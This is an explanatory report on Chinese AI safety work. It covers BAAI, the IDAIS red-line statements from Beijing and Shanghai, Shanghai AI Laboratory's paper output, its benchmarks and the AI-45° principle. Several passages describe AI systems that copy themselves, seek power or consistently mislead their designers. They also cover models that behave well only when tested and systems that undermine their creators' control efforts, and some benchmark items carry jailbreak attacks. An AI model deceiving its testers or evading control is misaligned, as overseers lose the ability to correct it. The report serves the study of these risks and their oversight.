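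Peking University's role is easy to confuse with BAAI's because one of the university's laboratories co-wrote the 2025 study and the university is a partner in FlagSafe. But the university also has its own safety groups, including the LLM Safety Alignment Center at its innovation centre in Shanghai. The center belongs to a team led by Yang Yaodong, who works on making models follow human values. The team's work includes BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and Safe RLHF, a method of training models on human feedback about both helpfulness and harm. The university's description of the center does not mention BAAI, and ties between the two institutions are not enough to credit BAAI with these results.

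### Does BAAI test its own models?

BAAI can test its own models with FlagEval, which is open to any foundation model. It is less clear whether its models have to pass a safety test before release. The FlagSafe announcement includes no promise to run the platform on BAAI's own models or to hold back any that do badly.

National rules may not fill the gap. According to Concordia AI, the CAC's review deals mainly with political content and other domestic concerns, and it covers chatbots and image generators offered to the public. So for a downloadable model, the duty to undergo review seems to fall on whoever builds a public product from it.

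Testing before release is especially important for downloadable models, because the developer can't recall copies and users can retrain a model to remove its safeguards. The FlagEval team's own warning about open-weight models therefore applies to BAAI as much as to DeepSeek, and is more pressing for agents such as AREX, BAAI's tool for scientific research. A useful safety report on AREX would show how it responds when a research task leads towards a toxic chemical or a dangerous pathogen.

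### Is BAAI mainly a convener?

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank that published *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, concluded in 2024 that BAAI's most significant contributions to AI safety were likely in promoting international cooperation. It credited BAAI with some work in all three functions of an AI safety institute, but recommended that foreign institutes partner with it only on international cooperation. It recommended Shanghai AI Laboratory as a partner on technical research and evaluations as well.

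This was a reasonable judgement on the evidence from 2024. BAAI's conferences and the international dialogue it co-hosted in Beijing dealt directly with catastrophic risk, while FlagEval had no test for loss of control. But an outside survey can find meetings more easily than technical work, which may appear under a university's name or not at all. For example, the survey could not obtain the drafts of BAAI's two national standards, so it could not tell whether they dealt with safety.

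The 2025 study weakens the 2024 judgement somewhat, because it gave developers anywhere specific evidence about how reasoning models fail, but it did not cover dangerous capabilities or agents. The field around BAAI has also grown. Concordia AI counted about 18 frontier-safety papers a month from Chinese institutions in 2024, up from about seven in 2023, and most of the new research groups were in universities. Those groups could replace BAAI's testing more easily than its role as a convener, so the judgement probably still holds. The best reason to revise it would be published FlagSafe results on what agents can do without human help.

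## What did the international safety dialogues in Beijing and Shanghai agree, and what followed?

BAAI's best-known work as a convener is the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which it co-hosted in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The Chinese and foreign scientists who met there agreed on five "red lines", things that no AI system should do or be able to do. The series returned to China in July 2025, with Shanghai AI Laboratory as one of the hosts, and the signatories warned that some existing AI systems could already undermine their makers' attempts to control them. Neither statement binds a government or a company. Chinese policy documents and safety tests have since come to cover many of the same topics, but the evidence that the dialogues caused this is circumstantial.

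### How a dialogue works

Four computer scientists convened the first meeting, in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. They were Yoshua Bengio; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University; and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). More than 20 scientists and governance experts came from China, North America and Europe. Only some of them signed the joint statement, according to Tsinghua AIR (2023), so attending a dialogue doesn't mean endorsing its conclusions.

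The Safe AI Forum, which Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded, organises the series, usually with a local partner. In 2024 the forum was a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. The organisers say in their overview, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, that the forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. They do not name its donors or explain how the forum and its Chinese partners shared the costs of the two meetings in China.

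Most of the guests are computer scientists. The others include scholars of governance, retired politicians and diplomats, and a few people from companies. The organisers Heide and Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, also signed each of the first four statements. Most participants seem to have taken extreme risks from AI seriously before they attended, so a "consensus" among them is weaker evidence than it sounds of what Chinese or Western scientists in general believe.

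In Beijing the scientists spent the first day presenting research and discussing possible regulation, and agreed a statement that they presented to officials and company heads on the second day. One day is very little time to negotiate such a detailed text in two languages, so somebody probably prepared a draft beforehand. The organisers don't say in their accounts who prepares drafts or how the group settles disagreements. This would be useful to know, because vague wording can often let people sign the same sentence while still disagreeing.

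### The red lines agreed in Beijing

BAAI was the Safe AI Forum's partner for the Beijing meeting, held at the Aman Summer Palace hotel. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' announcement, lists BAAI's Zhang Hongjiang and Huang Tiejun among the computer scientists who worked on the statement. Both signed the statement, as did BAAI's president, Wang Zhongyuan.

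About two dozen people signed, and slightly more than half of them worked in China. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang Ya-Qin and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google the year before, among the signatories. Zeng Yi, who had led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, also signed, as did Xue Lan, the Tsinghua professor who chaired the committee behind China's national AI principles. The chief executives of two Chinese AI companies, Zhipu AI and RealAI, signed too, along with the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Nobody from a leading Western AI company signed in Beijing, though a researcher at the American company Anthropic signed the next two statements.

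The full text of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets five limits:

- An AI system should not be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This covers exact copies as well as new systems of similar or greater ability.
- It should not take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- It should not substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
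- It should not be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- It should not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely, or how able, it is to cross any of the other lines.

Three of these limits apply to what a system can do, even if it never does it. A model that could carry out a damaging cyberattack but always refused would still exceed the cyberattack limit. Refusal tests like FlagEval's therefore can't show that a model is within the limit. The tester would have to remove the safeguards, give the model tools and see how far it got. The limit on seeking power applies only to a system's actions, so a company could meet it by training a very capable model not to seek power.

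To judge whether a model breaks the weapons limit by "substantially" increasing someone's ability to design a weapon, a tester has to know how far the same person would get with textbooks and an ordinary internet search. The signatories did not say how large an increase would count, and they gave no figure for "serious" losses or any test for "undue" influence. The limit on deception protects the tests for the other limits, since a system that can reliably mislead its examiners could pass all of them.

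The signatories acknowledged that much of this work remained. They called for ways to turn the red lines into working tests before any system posed a meaningful risk of crossing them, and for investment in red-teaming and automated testing under human supervision. They said it was up to developers to show "convincingly" that their systems will stay within the red lines, whether through rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Only experiments look practical for the largest models at present, and they can more easily show that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one.

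They also wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above some threshold of computing power or capability, so that officials would know which advanced systems were in their territory and could stop dangerous ones. They wanted national rules to follow common global standards, checked by an international audit. A country whose rules failed the audit would face a severe penalty, the loss of access to global markets. The audit would require the United States and China to let outsiders judge their AI laws.

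The last recommendation was that AI developers and government funders spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. Three people who had led BAAI, which develops AI and receives government funds, signed it. Safety remains a small part of BAAI's work, so the institute would have to change a great deal to follow the recommendation.

### Deception and control in Shanghai

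The third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, discussed enforcing the Beijing red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The fourth took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before the city's World AI Conference. Its Chinese hosts were Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads. It produced a statement known as the Shanghai Consensus, whose Chinese heading calls for keeping advanced AI aligned with human intentions and under human control, for the sake of human wellbeing.

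The list of 32 signatories differs from Beijing's. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended but did not sign, though two of his researchers did. Nobody from BAAI signed either. BAAI was not a host this time, so its absence may mean only that the organisers worked with another city's institutions. The new signatories include a co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun and two officials of CAICT. The CAICT signatures may be the most useful for policy because CAICT influences standards and companies.

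Brian Tse of Concordia AI also signed. Concordia published one of the more detailed English accounts of the meeting, so that account is not independent of the signatories. It does disclose his part in the meeting.

The signatories had treated deception as a danger to prevent in Beijing, but in Shanghai they said that some current systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and gave examples and case studies. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter about the Shanghai conference, identifies this claim as the main change from earlier IDAIS statements, which had mostly described the risks as future ones.

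The danger resembles the "treacherous turn" in Huang and Gao's 2021 paper. A model that behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested will reassure its developer, who may then give it more access to money, computers or other AI systems. The FlagEval team later found mismatches between models' reasoning and their answers, which would make such a model harder to catch.

The signatories made three requests in response. One was that developers be required to give assurance that an advanced model is safe, through rigorous evaluations, red-teaming, and monitoring before and after release. Monitoring after release matters because ordinary use might expose a model that behaves well only in tests. NetEase's *WAIC 2025* (2025), a self-published article, adds third-party assessment, compulsory disclosure of risks, and a way to switch a model off at any time. These details are plausible,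 but the source is weak.

The second request was for "global verifiable red lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Verification could mean checking that a model stays within a limit, which is an unsolved problem in computer science when the model may be deceptive. It could also mean checking that a company or government is honest about its own testing, which is closer to arms control. An inspector would need enough access to a developer's systems to confirm a claim, but the developer would want to protect its trade secrets, and its government might want to keep foreigners out. An international body could begin by agreeing on common tests, which would require less trust than inspections.

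The third request was for research on systems that are "safe by design". Developers now mostly train a capable model and then try to correct its behaviour. The signatories want methods that make a system safe from the start, so that its safety doesn't depend on corrections that a deceptive model might evade or a user might remove. Nobody yet knows how to do this for systems as general as today's leading models.

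### What changed between the two statements

The signatories gave deception one sentence in the Beijing statement, but in Shanghai they built the whole statement around it and cited observed cases. There they also asked for monitoring after release as well as tests before it. Concordia describes the Shanghai red lines as "behavioral", which suggests a shift from banning abilities towards banning conduct. That would make the limits easier to accept, since many useful systems have abilities that someone could misuse, but harder to verify in advance, because a developer would have to predict how a model will behave.

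The three main requests made in Shanghai omit several of the most concrete demands from Beijing: the registration of large training runs, the loss of market access for countries that fail an international audit, and the target of spending a third of research budgets on safety. The budget target is arguably the greatest loss, because it was the only one an outsider could have checked with simple arithmetic.

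In Beijing, the signatories wanted working tests for the red lines before any system posed a meaningful risk of crossing them. Sixteen months later in Shanghai, many of the same people reported that existing systems had the ability and inclination to undermine control, and they were still asking for an international body to agree on standards. Their report doesn't prove that any system had crossed the Beijing limit on deception, which applies only to a system that can mislead its overseers "consistently" and about the other red lines. But without an agreed test, nobody could confidently rule this out.

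The fifth dialogue, in London in 2026, turned to cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the Safe AI Forum and an Oxford University group as the dialogue's hosts.

### Safety at BAAI's own conferences

BAAI also holds a conference in Beijing every June, which reaches a broader audience than a closed dialogue can. The 2026 conference drew more than 10,000 people in person and over 5 million online, according to a BAAI press release that Barchart carried. Past speakers include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

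Safety was on the 2026 programme, but apparently not as the main topic. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster's international service, lists it after world models (AI that reasons about the physical world), agents and robotics. HyperAI Super Neural's *From Wudao to Wujie* (2026) mentions keynotes on AI safety and reinforcement learning by Whitfield Diffie and Andrew Barto. Barto is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, so Diffie presumably gave the safety talk. Diffie is a cryptographer, and the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so his talk may have been more about protecting systems from attackers than about loss of control.

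The conference has strong official support, but little of it concerns safety. Beijing's mayor, Yin Yong, spoke at the opening in 2025, and Beijing Daily's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025) reports that he described AI as a driver of industrial transformation. This doesn't show whether the conference's safety content has grown or shrunk, which would require a count of safety sessions and their attendees for each year.

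Concordia counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance at Shanghai's World AI Conference in 2025, compared with 15 in 2024, out of more than 100. Safety still became more prominent, because 2025 was the first year in which one of the main sessions was explicitly about it.

### Did anything follow?

Senior Chinese officials heard the conclusions of both meetings in person. The organisers report that officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines, but they don't name the officials, and expressing enthusiasm did not commit them to anything. Around the Shanghai meeting, Hinton met Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, and later met a vice minister of science. Both officials spoke about balancing development with safety. Concordia thinks it likely that Hinton raised loss of control, though the official summaries don't specify which risks came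 up.

Chinese policy has moved in the direction the scientists wanted. Six months after the Beijing meeting, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 included weapons and loss of human control in its framework of AI risks. In July 2026, Xi Jinping mentioned loss of control in a speech that also called for monitoring, early-warning and emergency-response systems, according to MIRI. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, identifies this as Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

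Xi's words are compatible with the Shanghai Consensus, but they don't show that he accepts its account of the danger. The same commentary points to an essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before, which seems to use a broader idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power in a society full of AI. A leader worried about that might want quite different policies from one worried about a model that deceives its testers.

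The dialogues are also only one of several routes by which these ideas could have reached Chinese officials. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi were advising the government on AI years before IDAIS existed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the creation of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, as a victory for "policy entrepreneurs" who had long warned about catastrophic risks, and as an example of international ideas spreading into a different political system. Some of those people may have used IDAIS statements to support their case at home. It's hard to separate the statements' effect from that of the well-connected people who signed them.

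The dates and wording of the company commitments suggest a source other than the dialogues. CAICT's industry alliance published the first set in December 2024, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* finds that they closely mirror promises that companies around the world made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. A revised version appeared on 26 July 2025, the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended. That was too soon for the Shanghai Consensus to have shaped it, though people from CAICT could have carried ideas between the two groups beforehand. The revision added promises to prevent risks in "frontier fields" and to take part in global dialogues on safety, and the number of signatories rose from 17 to 22. It also dropped references to agents and robots, and it did not define the frontier risks that companies should prevent.

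The closest match to the Beijing red lines is a research framework for managing frontier risk, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published in the same week as the Shanghai meeting. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, self-replication and deception, which correspond to four of the five Beijing limits. It has no separate heading for power-seeking, and it adds manipulation of people and collusion between AI systems. Two of the laboratory's researchers had signed in Venice, so they certainly knew the Beijing list, but they also knew the frameworks of foreign AI companies, which cover many of the same dangers.

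Zeng, who signed in Beijing, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who signed in Shanghai, later launched an international research network on AI development and governance, Beijing Normal University reported. The announcement does not credit IDAIS, and the two men may well have known each other before the dialogues.

### Can statements that bind nobody be useful?

The people who signed had no power to carry out what they asked for, such as registering training runs or closing markets. The few company executives who signed didn't commit their companies to the red lines, and the host institutes made no commitment either. Companies don't always keep even the promises they make in their own names. AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. If companies neglect their own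 pledges, a statement by scientists is unlikely to restrain them.

Supporters reply that scientists can build trust and agree on terms before governments are ready to negotiate. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares IDAIS with the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955, a warning about nuclear war, and with the conferences that followed it, where Soviet and Western scientists regularly discussed arms control during the Cold War. Noema belongs to the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice dialogue, so it has an interest in the comparison.

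The comparison is partly fair, but the nuclear powers could eventually count each other's missiles from satellites, and there is no equivalent way to count a model's dangerous abilities. Goodwill between scientists therefore helps less with AI than it did with nuclear weapons, unless it leads to methods of verification. Dong, a Tsinghua commentator, makes a similar point about AI companies in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, arguing that others should be able to verify safety rather than rely on a developer's good intentions.

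The case for shared definitions is stronger, because later documents have used them. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, the scientists who met in Venice asked developers to show their national authorities that their systems would not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. A World Economic Forum article (2025) cites the Beijing statement in proposing red lines on self-replication, breaking into computers and helping to build weapons of mass destruction. Diplomats who start from an existing list can spend their time on thresholds and tests.

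Governments may also be converging on what to do about such dangers. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, argues that both countries favour testing the most advanced models for dangerous abilities before release. It cites a US executive order for a voluntary scheme that would give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, and Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, a guideline for developers with no legal force. Companies in either country could still decline to take part, but if both schemes tested for the same abilities, each side could at least understand the other's results.

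## How much of China's AI safety research comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory?

Shanghai AI Laboratory accounts for roughly one in ten papers in Concordia AI's database of Chinese research on frontier AI safety, according to *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk. That is a large share for one institution, and the laboratory probably produces more than any other state-backed institute. It is less clear whether it produces more than the leading universities, which the state also funds.

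### How fast the total has grown

Concordia AI released the latest edition of its report *State of AI Safety in China* on 14 July 2026, with a website for exploring the database. *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast about host Nathan Labenz's two-week visit, gives the database's monthly total as 50 to 60 papers by mid-2026.

Labenz compares this with "a couple" of papers a month in 2023 and concludes that output has grown more than tenfold. Concordia's earlier figures suggest a slightly smaller increase. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it counted an average of six papers a month over seven months of 2023 and nearly 15 a month over the following six months. Growth from six a month to 50 or 60 is eight- to tenfold.

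If the laboratory also wrote a tenth of the most recent papers, it now produces five or six a month, about as many as the whole country did in mid-2023. This estimate is rough because the one-in-ten figure may cover the entire database, and the laboratory's share could have changed since 2023.

Labenz also estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred safety papers a month. He got this range by asking AI chatbots, so it can't support a precise comparison. He cautions that the number of papers is a crude measure of research.

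### What Concordia counts as a safety paper

The 2024 edition describes the counting rules in some detail, though Concordia may have changed them since. Concordia collected papers and preprints to which Chinese authors had made a "substantial contribution". Preprints are papers posted online before peer review, so the total includes some work that no journal or conference had accepted.

Concordia counted only papers that studied frontier models, which meant mainly large general-purpose models or AI for scientific research. It admits that this leaves out many safety papers about smaller models. The rule probably favors Shanghai AI Laboratory, because a laboratory that trains large models can study them more easily than a university group with little computing power can. It also lowers the count of papers on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, because researchers often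 do that work on small models.

Concordia also had to separate the two meanings of *anquan*. It excluded autonomous weapons and most work on security, such as protecting a model's data or the buildings where developers train it. But it kept research on cyberattacks that use AI and on attacks that make a model misbehave.

The remaining category is still broad. It covers alignment (making a model's behaviour follow human intentions), resistance to attack, testing, interpretability, deepfake detection and hidden watermarks that identify AI-written text. A paper on watermarks therefore adds as much to the total as one on whether a model seeks power. Measuring the laboratory's contribution to research on loss of control would require a separate count of papers on that subject.

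ChinaTalk's figure comes from the same database, so it doesn't confirm the count independently of Concordia, the laboratory's partner on its risk framework. But the papers are public, so an outsider could check the count by recording every author's affiliation for one year of papers in the database.

### How the counting method can change the ranking

Concordia uses a different rule to list leading groups than to count papers. For the 2024 edition, it looked at the last two or three authors on each paper, whom it calls "anchor" authors. In computer science these are usually the senior researchers who supervised the work. A group qualified if at least one of its researchers was an anchor author on three or more papers. *R²AI*, a 2025 paper on building resilient AI, lists the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, last, so it would count towards the laboratory's total under this rule.

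Concordia's 2024 list had eleven groups, mostly in universities. The previous list had thirteen, but Concordia removed five for publishing too little, merged two at Tsinghua and added four. The 2024 list included Shanghai AI Laboratory and groups from Peking University, Fudan University, Microsoft Research Asia and ByteDance.

The list counts Shanghai AI Laboratory as one group but splits large universities into several. Tsinghua's language-processing laboratory and its conversational AI group have separate entries, for example, as do two groups at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Shanghai AI Laboratory could therefore rank above every Tsinghua group and still publish less than Tsinghua as a whole. Comparing groups helps someone choose which team to visit, but identifying the largest state producer of safety research requires totals for whole institutions.

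Joint papers are a further problem because they can be counted in different ways. Full counting gives every institution on a paper one credit, while fractional counting divides a single credit among the institutions or authors.

Suppose that a laboratory appears on ten papers. It wrote two of them alone and eight with a partner university, and each joint paper has eight authors, two of them from the laboratory. A rival university wrote seven papers alone. The three methods give these scores:

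| Counting method | Laboratory | Rival university |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full credit for each institution | 10 | 7 |
| One credit divided equally between institutions | 2 + (8 × ½) = 6 | 7 |
| One credit divided equally between authors | 2 + (8 × ¼) = 4 | 7 |

The laboratory ranks first under full counting and second under both fractional methods. It took part in ten of the 17 papers, or 59 per cent, but its share is 35 per cent if the credit for each paper is divided among institutions and 24 per cent if it is divided among authors. Full counting helps show how widely an institution collaborates, while fractional counting gives a better idea of how much of the work it did.

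Shanghai AI Laboratory works with many universities, so if the one-in-ten figure comes from full counting, fractional counting would probably lower its share. Its rank might not change, because university groups also write joint papers and would lose credit too. A fair ranking would apply the same method to every institution and also publish the results under at least one other method.

### Why so much safety research happens in public institutions

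ChinaTalk argues that Chinese safety research lacks money more than it lacks interested people. Independent safety organisations have "basically no money", and a graduate who wants to work on AI risk has few options beyond a poorly funded doctorate or a handful of jobs.

Private donors do not fill the gap. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in donations in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Most Chinese donations come from companies, and more than half of the total goes to health and education. A 2016 law requires foreign donors to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public-security authorities oversee the system. ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors give between $250 million and $600 million a year to AI safety, but little of this could easily reach a Chinese organisation.

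These conditions favour an institute with public money and its own computers. They also affect which questions researchers study. In ChinaTalk's view, small American non-profits can spend years on an idea that neither the government nor a large company considers important, whereas state institutions are more hierarchical. A high share for Shanghai AI Laboratory could therefore indicate weakness in the wider field if the laboratory's researchers avoid unpopular questions and nobody else has the money to pursue them.

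The laboratory's share of China's AI safety research could fall, even while its own output grows, if more universities host AI safety hubs like the one launched at Tsinghua in July 2026. Labenz attended the launch, where the organisers planned to bring in foreign researchers and send students abroad. They told him that the money came from neither the government nor the university, and he took it to be philanthropic.

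### The laboratory's teams and test platforms

According to ChinaTalk, large state-backed bodies treat safety as a minor function, and Shanghai AI Laboratory is the closest thing to an exception. The lab has a dedicated Safety and Trustworthy AI programme, and in 2026 it released a safety platform called Shu'an (书安). But its safety researchers compete with its model developers for money and computing power.

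Shao Jing has led the laboratory's Large Model Safety Team, according to Concordia AI's account of its forum at the World AI Conference. Zhou Bowen has given the laboratory's safety work a public slogan, the AI-45° principle, and the laboratory has trained a model, SafeWork-R1, to apply it.

OpenCompass, the laboratory's best-known testing platform, lets users run many different tests on AI models. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes it as widely used, but only some of its tests concern safety, and other groups designed some of those safety tests. A safety score on OpenCompass therefore does not necessarily come from the laboratory's own safety research. The platform's more practical contribution is to make it easier to test many models in the same way.

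### SALAD-Bench and the benchmarks of 2023 and 2024

The laboratory's most ambitious early safety benchmark was *SALAD-Bench* (2024), with about 30,000 questions. Its developers thought older benchmarks had failed to anticipate new kinds of harmful content. *SALAD-Bench* groups its questions into six domains, divided into 16 tasks and then 66 categories. Scores at each level can reveal a weakness that an overall average would hide, for example if a model handles abusive language well but readily writes malicious software.

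People wrote some of the questions, and OpenAI's GPT models generated others. The developers then made harder versions, some of which include a jailbreak attack while others test defences against such attacks. Another set is multiple-choice. Software marks the answers, with separate judges for written and multiple-choice answers, because people could not read tens of thousands of replies for every new model.

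The benchmark can therefore compare attacks and defences as well as models. A researcher could ask the same dangerous question plainly, then with an attack, and then with both an attack and a defence. If the model refuses the plain question but answers the disguised one, its safeguards depend too much on wording, which a test with only plain questions would miss.

According to the 2024 edition of Concordia's report, some of the questions concern frontier risks, including biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and psychological manipulation. Like FlagEval, the benchmark scores a model's answers and doesn't test what the model could do with real tools. OpenEval, a Tianjin University benchmark from about the same time, came closer to covering loss of control, with questions on power-seeking and self-awareness, but it also relied on models' answers.

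A benchmark's size is a poor guide to its value for assessing frontier risk. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of methods for attacking AI models to find their weaknesses, lists SALAD-Bench and SciMT-Safety in a table of safety benchmarks. SciMT-Safety has only 432 questions, but all of them concern the misuse of AI in science. They could be more useful to a government worried about chemical weapons than thousands of questions about insults or bias.

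FLAMES, another benchmark from the laboratory, tests for ordinary harmlessness and for Chinese values such as harmony. This makes it more useful to a company offering a chatbot in China than to someone studying frontier risk. The laboratory's researchers also studied whether safety training still works when a user rewrites a request as computer code. This work is more relevant to severe harm, because a model that detects dangerous requests only in ordinary sentences would be easy to misuse.

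SALAD-Bench and FLAMES are now mainly of historical interest. They predate today's reasoning models and long-running agents, newer models may have been trained on their questions, and it is unclear whether the laboratory still updates either. They could still help compare models from 2024 or check that a new model has not lost a basic safeguard, but they are not enough to show that a current model is safe.

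### DeepSight and the move inside the model

In its newer work, the laboratory investigates why a model fails as well as how often. *DeepSight* (2026) is an open-source toolkit that combines DeepSafe, which evaluates a model's safety from its answers, with DeepScan, which adds white-box diagnosis, an approach BAAI's FlagSafe also covers. The researchers used the toolkit to test various models for both content risks and frontier risks, so its scope is broader than a test for unwelcome speech.

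They describe the combination of DeepSafe and DeepScan as a closed loop. A developer might use DeepSafe to find that a model gives dangerous answers to certain chemistry questions, and DeepScan to investigate the cause. If the model did not recognise the danger, it may need better training examples. If it recognised the danger but answered anyway, more examples of dangerous questions might not help. After changing the model, the developer would run the evaluation again.

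The researchers conclude that tools like this can move safety work from patching failures to preventing them. That is a reasonable aim, but joining two tools does not show that the diagnosis is correct. To demonstrate this convincingly, researchers would need to use a diagnosis to predict a failure that nobody had yet observed, then repair the model without making it worse at other tasks. They would also need to compare the repair with ordinary safety training, which might produce the same improvement with fewer resources.

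White-box work requires access to a model's weights and activations. The laboratory has this access for its own models and for any open-weight model, but not for closed models from companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSight could therefore compare the answers of open and closed models, but could examine the internals of only the open ones unless a company gave it special access.

### How much of the work do students and joint appointees do?

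No published count shows how many of the laboratory's safety papers depend on students. Concordia's anchor-author rule doesn't measure this, because it is based on the names listed last on a paper, while the student who did most of the experiments is often listed first. A group could therefore qualify through one professor even if students from another institution did nearly all the daily work.

Joint appointments make credit harder to assign. Zhou is a university professor as well as the laboratory's director, so a paper he supervises might be credited to the laboratory, the university or both. If an author lists two employers, the paper could count fully toward each, even though one may have paid for all the computing.

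Students probably do much of the work. Labenz observed that universities in China do much of the safety research that non-profits do in the United States, and ChinaTalk describes a doctorate as one of the few ways into the field. Such collaboration is normal in computer science, and the laboratory's contribution is still real. It may have supplied the problem, the supervision and expensive computers that the students could not have used elsewhere.

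The mix of permanent staff and students affects what would happen if public funding changed. If most of the researchers are permanent staff, the laboratory can keep its benchmarks up to date and build on earlier results. If they are mostly students, expertise may leave when they graduate, and a benchmark can go without maintenance once its first author has a new job. First-author affiliations and the number of safety staff who stay for several years would show which is closer to the truth.

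### Does volume bring influence?

Outsiders use some of the laboratory's tools. The best evidence is for OpenCompass, which *Chinese AISI Counterparts* found to be broadly used. The evidence for SALAD-Bench is weaker. Its inclusion in a survey shows that other researchers knew about it, but not that a company used it before releasing a model. Developers also had many alternatives, since Concordia AI had recorded more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations by the end of 2024.

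Academic honours are an even less direct measure. For the 2024 edition of its report, Concordia looked for senior safety researchers in each leading group who had been nominated for a best-paper award or ranked among the most-cited 2 per cent of scientists in their field. Shanghai AI Laboratory was one of eight groups with at least one such researcher. Concordia acknowledges that these measures are incomplete and out of date. A scientist could also have earned either honour for work unrelated to safety.

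The laboratory may have more influence through Zhou's work on standards than through its papers. He chairs the AI safety working group of the standards committee TC260. The group's vice-chairs include representatives of CAICT and of CNCERT, the national centre that responds to cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. ChinaTalk describes the group as arguably the most consequential AI safety body in China. One test that the group writes into a standard could affect more models than a hundred papers, although the laboratory would share the credit with the other members.

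The growth in research has not led Chinese companies to publish many safety results. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, and only nine had results by launch. Companies may run tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. Still, the result should discourage anyone who hoped that more research would lead companies to publish safety tests routinely.

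Researchers can publish many papers on open-weight models without having access to any model before its release, when a warning would be most useful. Shanghai AI Laboratory can test its own models before release, but those are not necessarily the most capable in China. Early access to the strongest models from companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, with permission to publish the results, would help it manage frontier risk more than a larger share of the papers in Concordia's database would.

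## What does Shanghai AI Laboratory's AI-45° principle claim, and can it be tested?

The AI-45° principle is Shanghai AI Laboratory's claim that AI systems should become safer at the same pace as they become more capable. On a graph of safety against capability, equal progress follows a 45-degree line. The principle is mainly a recommendation, although the laboratory calls it a "law". Nobody can test it as it stands because the laboratory has not fixed the units on either axis. The narrower claim that one course of training can improve both safety and capability is testable, and the laboratory trained a model called SafeWork-R1 to demonstrate it.

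### From a speech to a paper

Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, presented the principle on 4 July 2024 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *让人工智能既“聪明”又可信* (Gao, Ye and colleagues, 2024), a newspaper report from the same day, describes the graph he showed. The horizontal axis showed capability, which was growing exponentially. The vertical axis showed safety techniques such as red-teaming and guardrails. Zhou said these techniques were fragmented and that developers applied them too late. He called the result "lame" (跛脚的) development and blamed unequal investment in talent and computing power. He put safety's share of investment at only 1 per cent, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024), though he doesn't explain in the quotation what he counted as investment.

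Zhou allowed for short-term swings around the line but said that, over the long term, AI should not stay below it, where safety lags behind capability, or above it, where safety runs ahead. The conference organiser's English press release, Barchart's *Closure Ceremony of WAIC 2024* (2024), says this is because a long imbalance would hinder technology and its industrial use. It also calls development and safety "the two wings of AI". Zhou's warning against too much safety as well as too little fits easily with that official language.

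Zhou and three colleagues published a fuller version that December, *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that capability and safety "should ideally progress in parallel", improving at the same rate. They allowed some flexibility "within a defined range" but did not define the range. They placed the red lines from the Beijing dialogue in the lower right of the graph, where capability is high and safety low, and added a yellow line as an early warning.

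The principle combines a factual claim, that safety now lags far behind capability, with a norm, that developers should correct this. *R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the laboratory, adds something closer to a forecast. It argues that persistent dips below the line increase the risk of "catastrophic misalignment", while staying above it may stall innovation unnecessarily. Testing this forecast would require an agreed way to tell which models are below the line.

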